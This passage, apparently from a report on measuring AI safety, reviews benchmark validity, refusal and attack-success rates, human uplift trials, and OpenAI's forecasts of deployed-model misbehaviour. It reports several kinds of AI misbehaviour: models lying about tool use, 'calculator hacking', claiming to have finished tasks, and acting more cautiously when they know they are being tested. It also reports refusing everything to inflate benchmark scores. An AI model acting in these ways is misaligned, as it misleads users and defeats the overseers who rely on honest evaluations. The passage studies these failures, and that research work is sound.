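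The refusal rates for violence and sexual content are only about four percentage points apart, but the model would answer six to ten times as many sexual requests as violent ones, depending on which set of rates is right.

The weighting cannot change how models rank within one category, but it can change their overall order. Claude 3 Opus refused 84.4 per cent of the benchmark's requests and the smaller Llama 3 refused 70.9 per cent. But when the four weighted categories are added up, Opus answered about 20 requests per 1,000 and Llama about 14, because Opus refused fewer of the sexual requests, which make up most of the weighted total.

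The example shows only that an overall refusal rate depends heavily on the mix of requests in the test. It does not show that Opus is the more dangerous model, because the total counts a sexual story written for an adult the same as help with an attack. The formula also assumes that models refuse ordinary users' requests as often as they refuse test prompts, and WildChat's users may not be typical.

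Estimates of harm can also depend on how many people use a model. Yu and colleagues estimated how much harm chatbots might do to American teenagers in scenarios about suicide attempts. The ChatGPT and Claude models they tested each fell below the team's standard for a good response 12.5 per cent of the time. But the estimate of potential harm was about 14 times as large for ChatGPT, mainly because the team assumed it reached 59 per cent of these users and Claude 3 per cent. A health authority could use that estimate to decide where to act first, but it would mislead a parent who wanted to know which chatbot answers better.

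### Safety scores that track general ability

Developers can also raise some safety scores just by training a more capable model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how common this is. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, put them on a common scale, and calculated the single weighted total that best separated the models. This capability score accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the 12 tests. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety score, with safety scores arranged so that higher meant safer.

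| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
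| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability. The results were similar when Ren and colleagues replaced the capability score with the amount of computing power used in training.

Ren and colleagues call any correlation below 0.4 low, which puts MACHIAVELLI, at −0.50, among the benchmarks that do not track capability. But with 26 models, a correlation beyond about 0.39 in either direction is unlikely to be chance, so the more capable models in this group probably did behave worse in those games. The bias and jailbreak results in the table are compatible with no relation to capability.

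Two measures of calibration can differ widely in how strongly they correlate with accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims to be 70 per cent sure. Across language models, a direct measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy, while the Brier score, which researchers also use for calibration, had a correlation of 0.96.

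The Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error, and this term shrinks as accuracy rises. Suppose one model is right 60 per cent of the time and always gives its confidence as 60 per cent. Its calibration error is zero and its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Another model is right 90 per cent of the time but always gives its confidence as 100 per cent. Its Brier score is 0.10. Lower scores are better, so the second model scores better despite being overconfident. These figures use the simplest version of the score, which considers only whether the chosen answer is right. The Brier score can still show whether a change to one model improved its calibration, provided its accuracy stays the same.

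Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. A benchmark's high correlation with capability makes this easy, but the gains can still be useful, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions misleads fewer people however its developer achieved that. The criterion is mainly about where research effort should go, and *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post presenting the paper, urges researchers to work on problems that larger models will not solve anyway. A low correlation does not make a benchmark valid either, since random scores would also have one.

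*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) later tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, and found a less consistent link between safety scores and capability. The paper combined two knowledge tests into a capability score, whose correlation with resistance to jailbreaks was 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 across 41. Models from different developers often differed in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar, which would be hard to explain if the safety tests measured only capability. However, two knowledge tests may miss the skills that matter for agents.

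The choice of scoring formula also mattered in R-Judge, where a model reads records of agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. A score that gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with the knowledge test MMLU. The share of safe records labelled correctly, calculated from the same answers, had a correlation of 0.16 with MMLU.

### Whether the benchmarks measure one trait

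Leaderboards often average several safety benchmarks, which makes most sense if they all measure the same thing. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested this on eight benchmarks with 5,255 items and up to 192 models. Two of the four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute. They used a formula from educational testing for the probability that a model passes an item:

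P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones, and θ is the model's "ability", its tendency to give the answers the benchmark counts as correct. The team estimated θ for each model on each benchmark and looked for common factors behind the results of the 134 models with complete data.

One factor explained 47 per cent of the variation and three explained 77 per cent. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. The third factor is less certain because it rests mainly on two benchmarks, AdvBench and a health test. These are also the only two of the eight scored by a program that searches for set phrases, so the factor may partly reflect the scoring method. The team say they cannot cleanly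 decide between two factors and three.

The clearest result is that models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Each had a correlation of about −0.7 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful.

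Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that a model can raise its average score by refusing indiscriminately. Five of their eight benchmarks test refusal of harmful requests and one tests over-refusal. If every refusal of a harmful request counts as a pass, a model that refused everything would average 83 per cent on those six. A model that refused 80 per cent of the harmful requests and answered 90 per cent of the harmless ones would average 82 per cent, despite being far more useful and nearly as strict.

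Many benchmarks for agents do not test for over-refusal. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that 60 per cent of the benchmarks in its core set measure only unsafe behaviour, so they cannot distinguish a safe agent from one that refuses every task. R-Judge has a similar weakness. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models they tested.

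Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also looked for signs that a model was behaving unusually during a test. They told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then checked whether each model's pattern of passes and failures was plausible for its estimated ability. When the instruction covered only some of the items, the check flagged at least 90 per cent of the runs, with a false alarm rate of 10 per cent. When it covered every item, the check flagged only 35 per cent, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary model with higher ability. For much the same reason, FRE does not detect a scalp that has slid in one piece. Comparing the result with the same model's earlier ability estimate caught 84 per cent of the uniformly cautious runs, but this requires an honest earlier estimate.

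Even one benchmark can measure several traits at once. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the HarmBench results of 81 AI models from Stanford University's HELM Safety leaderboard. They hid a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest. The best single-trait statistical model gave the true result a typical probability of 72 per cent. A statistical model with separate traits for direct requests, requests within a longer context and requests for copyrighted text raised this to 77 per cent.

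A quarter of the HarmBench items ask for copyrighted text. A model that never memorised a song's lyrics cannot reproduce them, so it passes without having to refuse. Stewart and colleagues think this is probably why the copyright items behave differently from the rest. When they matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on the overall score, the two companies' models still differed on 13 items. When they matched the models on each of the three traits separately, only one difference remained. Two developers' models can therefore get the same total with different strengths, although a total that combines the traits may still be good enough for a rough ranking.

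The testing procedure also affects the total. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five harm benchmarks and concluded that their scores depend on the protocol and are not a fixed property of the model. A buyer who compares scores from two companies' own reports may therefore see differences caused by the companies' testing procedures.

### Refusal rate

Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and the refusal rate directly measures whether that training worked for requests like those in the test.

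A model's refusal rate measures harm only indirectly. When a model answers a harmful request, the answer may be wrong or too vague to use. Even a correct answer adds little if the user could have found it with a search engine. Measuring what it adds requires trials that compare people with and without the model. A refusal can also do harm, for example when a parent asks which household chemicals are poisonous and gets no answer.

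The rate may also stop distinguishing between models. On three of the four HELM Safety datasets that test refusal of harmful requests, the average pass rate is between 92 and 94 per cent, and almost every model passes almost every item. Those datasets can no longer show which leading model is safest, but Stewart and colleagues note that they may still be useful for weaker models. A developer could also use them to detect faults, as surgeons can use FRE.

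Fonseca Rivera and colleagues defend frequent, short tests for a similar purpose. They found that about ten well-chosen items are enough to estimate a model's score on some full benchmarks. Developers could use these tests to compare training methods or to notice when an update has changed a model's behaviour. They add that reproducing the full score with fewer items does not show that the score predicts safety in use.

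### Attack success rate

An attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that get disallowed output, depends on the attacks as much as on the model. With one well-known jailbreak, 11 of the 22 models that Wang and colleagues tested refused every request, a success rate of zero. When the team averaged over three jailbreaks, no model had a rate of zero.

Real attackers can also keep trying. Yu and colleagues cite a HarmBench result in which human-written jailbreaks got copyrighted material from GPT-4 Turbo 0.6 per cent of the time. If attempts succeeded independently at that rate, an attacker who made 100 would have a 45 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

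Yu and colleagues used the same 0.6 per cent to show which other figures are needed to turn an attack success rate into an estimated loss. They assumed a platform with 3.65 million queries a year, of which 1 per cent are jailbreaks. They put the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit at 0.2 per cent and the typical award at $31,591. Multiplying all these figures, including the 0.6 per cent, gives about $14,000 a year, which they round to the nearest power of ten, $10,000.

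The estimate is very rough, as they acknowledge. They had no figure for the share of jailbreaks that seek copyrighted text, so they in effect treated every jailbreak as if it did. They also used the midpoint on a logarithmic scale as the typical award, but an expected loss requires the ordinary average, which a few huge awards pull up. If the awards follow a lognormal curve with the spread the paper reports, the average is about 13 times the midpoint, and the expected loss is about $180,000 a year at the same attack success rate.

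The other factors can also differ between models, so a lower attack success rate may not mean less harm. Suppose attacks on one model succeed 10 per cent of the time, but the instructions it gives work only 1 per cent of the time. Attacks on a more capable model succeed 2 per cent of the time, and its instructions work 20 per cent of the time. An attacker would then get working instructions in 0.1 per cent of attempts on the first model and 0.4 per cent on the second. These numbers are invented, but Ren and colleagues found a strong relation between capability and weapons-related knowledge, which makes such a reversal plausible.

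Some test scores do depend on whether an attempt succeeds. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks and measures how much of each task it completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe, just like one that refuses. Of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared on three benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest, had the best AgentHarm score. It is impossible to tell from the score alone whether it refused the tasks or was unable to do them. If it was unable, a developer who gave the same agent better tools might find that it completes harmful tasks.

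Across 19 models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 (95 per cent interval 0.17 to 0.97) between AgentHarm scores and resistance to the three jailbreaks, after allowing for general knowledge. Because the two tests use different tasks and scoring procedures, this is some evidence that they measure a real tendency to comply with harmful requests. But both measure compliance, not what happens afterwards.

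HELM Safety describes HarmBench as a measure of how well jailbreaking techniques work. To test a safeguard, a researcher can run the same attacks on one model before and after adding it. The requests and the model's knowledge stay much the same, so a fall in the success rate is good evidence that the safeguard stops those attacks, though an attacker may switch to others.

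## Trials that measure what people do with AI

Most AI models affect the world through people, who decide what to ask, which answers to believe and what to do next. A test of the model alone doesn't measure those decisions. Similarly, registration error did not distinguish the novices from the experienced technician who tested navigation on a 3D-printed head.

A randomised trial measures what people and AI achieve together. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare how well the two groups do. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ in skill or motivation from people who don't. Researchers often call the improvement from AI "uplift".

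### Members of the public with a medical problem

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. They registered their plan in advance, so they could not change the question unnoticed after seeing the results. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

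Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each played the patient in up to two scenarios. Researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Names a relevant condition when alone | Names one in conversation with a participant | Picks the right course of action when alone |
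| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using these models did much worse than the models alone. No group of chatbot users named a relevant condition in more than 34.5 per cent of answers, or gave the right course of action in more than 44.2 per cent. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. Both chose the right course of action about equally often. That choice matters more for harm, since someone who calls an ambulance for the wrong reason still gets to hospital.

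Some of the loss happened because participants left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the team read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the information. Participants mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models' responses included a relevant condition in about 69 per cent of conversations, compared with 95 per cent when the models had the whole scenario.

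Participants also had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7 per cent were right, only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. The models were also inconsistent. When two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

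The team then checked whether tests that are easier to run would have predicted these failures. It selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. The models mostly scored above 60 per cent, roughly the pass mark for people. These scores were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did across the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on a topic where fewer than 20 per cent of its users succeeded.

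Another convenient test replaces the patient with a second AI model. In 300 such conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3 per cent of the time, both well above the figures for people. Their results for naming conditions were unrelated to those of real participants.

For the course of action, Bean and colleagues call the simulated patients "only weakly predictive", because the regression slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the three models. That may be too harsh. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients were right or all ten were wrong, and a predictor that jumps between 0 and 100 per cent gives a low slope even if it ranks the scenarios well. If the margins printed beside the slopes are 95 per cent intervals, the slopes correspond to correlations of roughly 0.7,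 0.6 and 0.4. These correlations are very uncertain with ten scenarios per model, but a developer might still use simulated patients to look for scenarios where people choose the wrong course of action. The simulations would not accurately estimate how often people do so.

The participants were paid £2.25 to play a role, and real patients may be more careful, or too frightened to think clearly. The models are also more than two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether users would benefit. Medical training does not seem to solve the problem either. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors were only marginally better at diagnosis with a language model. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

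### Novices in a biology laboratory

If people get less out of a model than its score suggests, a high score on dangerous knowledge overstates the risk of misuse.

By early 2025, AI models' scores on written biology tests looked alarming. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. This figure comes from an essay published by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and written by an organiser of a later laboratory trial.

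Novices could also use this knowledge to solve written and computer-based problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of these problems to people with little or no laboratory experience. Novices given models from the first half of 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat experts without AI on three of the four sets that allowed the comparison, though the models alone often did better than the novices using them. The estimate is less reliable than it looks because only ten people answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI.

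In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested models of the same period in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked on five tasks modelled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Neither group received any training in laboratory techniques, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

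The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

This is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people succeeded in either group that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by about two and a half.

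The team had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the success rate the team observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

The medical trial also found no significant difference in the course of action people chose, but that result is much more informative. With 600 answers per group and a success rate of about 43 per cent, a true difference of more than about seven percentage points between any chatbot and the control group is unlikely. When a trial finds no significant difference, the confidence interval shows how large an effect the trial could have missed.

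Other results suggest that the models helped a little in the laboratory. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others (p = 0.059). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 tracked steps, although the steps are not independent evidence, since only people who complete one can go on to the next. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after the low success rates had weakened the planned one.

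The best estimates are therefore that AI improved performance by a factor of about 4 on written problems and about 1.4 in the laboratory. The two numbers are not strictly comparable because the people and calculations differed, but most experts had expected a larger effect in the laboratory trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The respondents forecast that 12 per cent of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 per cent would complete them with it.

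One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans and their team from SecureBio and RAND went through the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that bad advice also played a part (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, 2026).

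Before assembling DNA by hand, participants had to choose the right fragments from a list, a step that requires only a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right fragments and only 12 (21 per cent) went on to produce the right DNA, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong fragments and then used them, and only 29 people used a combination of fragments and a method that could have worked. If those 29 are the right people to count, the success rate for the hands-on work was 41 per cent.

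So a model could outscore virologists on expert-written questions and still mislead a novice who described the problem badly. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poor prompts better. They think future trials could find a larger effect, and the 2025 result should not reassure anyone about current models.

In both trials, the scores overstated what people achieved with the models. A regulator who relied on the scores would be too cautious about novices making viruses and not cautious enough about chatbots giving medical advice.

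### Experienced programmers

In software, companies often judge AI by how much time their staff think it saves. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared such estimates with measured time. The 16 developers in the study had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years.

The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers defined the tasks before the coin toss, so longer code or work split into more pieces could not inflate the result. Earlier studies that counted lines of code or submitted changes lacked this protection.

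The tasks took the developers 19 per cent longer with AI (95 per cent interval 2 to 39). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Experts in economics and machine learning, who saw the details of the study beforehand, predicted cuts of nearly 40 per cent.

The slowdown is only moderately certain, because the interval nearly reaches zero and the developers recorded their own times. The gap between what the developers believed and what the trial measured is more certain. They thought AI had saved them 20 per cent of their time, but even the most favourable end of the interval is a slight slowdown.

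This result no longer describes current AI tools. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), Becker, Rush and colleagues reported a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI among the ten developers who had taken part before (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and 4 per cent less among the 47 newcomers (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

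Becker and colleagues believe that by early 2026 AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but they call their data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the speedup. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and the pay had fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, so some declined to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it.

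Random assignment cannot correct for tasks that never enter the trial. Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI saves 60 per cent of the time on half of them and nothing on the rest. The true saving is 30 per cent. If the developer holds back four-fifths of the tasks on which AI helps, the measured saving will be 10 per cent. Becker and colleagues therefore think their estimates are probably a lower bound.

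The latest experiment avoids the problem by letting everyone use AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, participants had eight hours to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. They were randomly assigned to work with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared two AI systems on a single task and did not measure how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

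METR (2026) also surveyed technical workers, again relying on self-reports despite what its first trial showed about them. Respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. Looking back, they put the figure for March 2025 at 1.3 times, although the trial had measured a slowdown during a period that included that month. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed, possibly because they knew about the trial.

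The value of work and the time it takes can also differ for good reasons. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes uplift on the tasks people used to do, on the tasks they do now, and in the value of their work. Someone who uses AI to build a small tool in one hour instead of 20 has not gained 19 hours if the tool was never worth building by hand.

AI companies particularly want to know whether AI speeds up their own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal records, surveys and interviews instead of a trial. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Outsiders cannot check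 the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The estimate also depends on benchmarks, which may not predict progress on harder, less well-defined work.

### Harms that trials miss

Trials, like small benchmarks, can include too few cases to detect rare harms. If a chatbot's advice led to a death once in 100,000 uses, the chance of even one such case among the medical trial's 1,800 answers from chatbot users would be under 2 per cent. A trial can show that people often misjudge how urgent their symptoms are, but measuring how often someone dies as a result requires records of a very large number of real uses.

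Trials with novice participants are also weak evidence about skilled misuse. An expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, so a model that barely helps a student might help a professional a great deal. The METR essay warns that trials of expert teams designing new weapons would be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when nobody has done the work before, and the research needs stricter oversight. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial for the UK AI Security Institute in which 157 people of differing skill attempted hacking challenges, but it was still meant to assess how much AI helps attackers at the lower end of the skill range.

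Participants may also be less practised than real users will become. The novices in the biology trial had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of those with access to the models never uploaded an image, though a photograph could have helped a model identify a problem. A determined attacker could spend months learning what works. But the heaviest AI users in the trial were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so more practice of the same kind might not have helped much.

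Companies released four new leading models while the biology trial was running, and the medical trial appeared in print about 16 months after its last participant finished. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they cannot wait for trials this long.

The essay proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that companies run on each new model between trials. A trial can cost less than a benchmark. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology questions, and adding another model to a trial adds little to the cost once the participants are in place. The proposal assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a trial reveals a problem after a model's release. That is possible when people use the model through the company's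 servers, but not when they have already downloaded it.

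## Records from deployed AI systems

When people use a model through a company's servers, the company can record what they ask and what the model answers. These records contain the requests people actually make, and they are numerous enough to count failures that occur once in 10,000 replies. A company can also use them to check its own tests, by estimating before release how often a new model will misbehave and then counting how often it does.

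### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI made this comparison for several versions of GPT-5. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took anonymised real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader (another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking) checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies served as the forecast. After release, the same grader checked a sample of the new model's real replies.

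The main test was on GPT-5.4, with about 700,000 real conversations from March 2026. The team registered its forecasts before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, still without looking at the real rates. The table shows some of the results, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
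| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

(In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.)

The simulation very accurately forecast a threefold rise in lying about tools, which a developer who expected no change from the previous model would have missed. But it also suggested that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, when the actual rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

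Across the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are over 100 times as common as others. For GPT-5.4, the paper's figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The data did not support the team's main hypothesis that the simulation would beat that assumption. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds but no better on average (p = 0.66).

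It came closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less. Developers most need to know about large changes, but before the release nobody knows which rates will change.

Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, one of OpenAI's usual safety tests, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Both methods predicted whether each of nine kinds of disallowed content would become more or less common in three successive releases. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times and Challenging Prompts 7 times.

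Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties. No model failed any of the prompts about extremism, so the test could not show a change. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The simulation's clearest advantage was therefore that it could still detect failures that Challenging Prompts no longer detected in any model.

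To find the source of the largest errors, the team had GPT-5.4 answer again in its own real conversations. The model and requests were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated surroundings, such as tools that responded differently. These differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team has since fixed what it thinks was the main cause, but only forecasts for later releases can show whether that was enough.

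Realistic test environments are hardest to provide for agents, because agents edit files and use outside services. An unreleased model could do real damage if the simulation gave it access to live systems. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the team used another model to simulate the tools' responses. At first, a model used to distinguish simulated sessions from real ones mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to chance, once the simulating model had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses.

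Because the requests come from real users, models seldom classify them as tests. A detector labelled 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real ones and at least 98.9 per cent of the items in each conventional evaluation.

The simulation can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the team later showed that an automated search of simulated replies would have found it before release. But this was a retrospective test on one fairly common failure, and very rare failures would probably not appear in the simulated replies at all.

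The comparison has a weakness similar to the systematic errors in surgery. The same grader judges both the forecast and the real replies, so its mistakes largely cancel out. If it misses half of all lies about tools, it halves both rates, and the forecast looks accurate even though the true rate is twice as high. OpenAI also wrote the forecasts, supplied the grader and holds the data. Registering the forecasts gives some protection, and the team did publish corrections that made its own method look worse. After the team fixed a mistake in the estimates from Challenging Prompts, the simulation outperformed them on six of nine kinds of content, down from eight.

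According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company now uses simulated deployment in its safety reviews, alongside targeted tests and deliberate attacks.

### Using public conversations instead

Outside researchers cannot repeat this work because OpenAI does not share its users' conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether WildChat could serve as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free use of a chatbot in 2023 and 2024. Five OpenAI models wrote new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, and a grader checked the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll, who both work at OpenAI, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in the company's own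 traffic.

The correlation between the two sets of rates was 0.65, partly just because some failures are common in every model. Individual forecasts could be far off, with 95 per cent of them within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

Someone choosing between models needs to know which one has more of a given failure. Sheahan and Carroll therefore ranked the models separately for each kind of misbehaviour, once using WildChat and once using real traffic. The average rank correlation was 0.57, so the WildChat rankings are informative but often put models in the wrong order. Williams and colleagues ran a similar comparison with three models and found that WildChat correctly predicted the better of two models 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

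WildChat did worst on six kinds of misbehaviour closely tied to agents and tools, such as claiming to have finished a task or promising to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the rest. These behaviours resemble a surgical target far from the markers. WildChat consists largely of short chats (about two-thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages), so it covers long tasks with tools poorly.

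The number 37 may not be a ratio of "multiplicative" errors, as Sheahan and Carroll describe it. A multiplicative error is the factor by which a forecast misses, and they report an average factor of 3.6 for all eight kinds of misalignment they tracked, including these six. If the six had errors 37 times as large as the other two, the average would be at least 28. The figure may instead compare the gaps between forecast and real rates. If so, some of the difference arises because these failures are more common. In GPT-5.4's traffic, they were six or seven times as common, on average, as the other kinds that Williams and colleagues tracked.

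The comparison with surgery is also limited because conversations have no equivalent of the TRE formula, so somebody has to measure the error for each new use. Unlike extra markers, another 100,000 short chats would help very little, because they would still contain few long tasks. The real traffic in this study came from ChatGPT, where such tasks are rarer than in OpenAI's coding product, so the results provide little evidence about how well WildChat would predict the behaviour of coding agents.

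In a further experiment, Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge replies from 15 models made by four companies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated safety test, the two rankings almost matched (a rank correlation of 0.97). This agreement doesn't show that either test predicts failures in use, which OpenAI couldn't check for its competitors' models because it has no access to their traffic.

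Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that the judge, an OpenAI model, may have favoured OpenAI's models. The ranking hardly changed when they used o3 as the judge instead, but o3 is also made by OpenAI and could have the same bias. A judge from another company would be a better check.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

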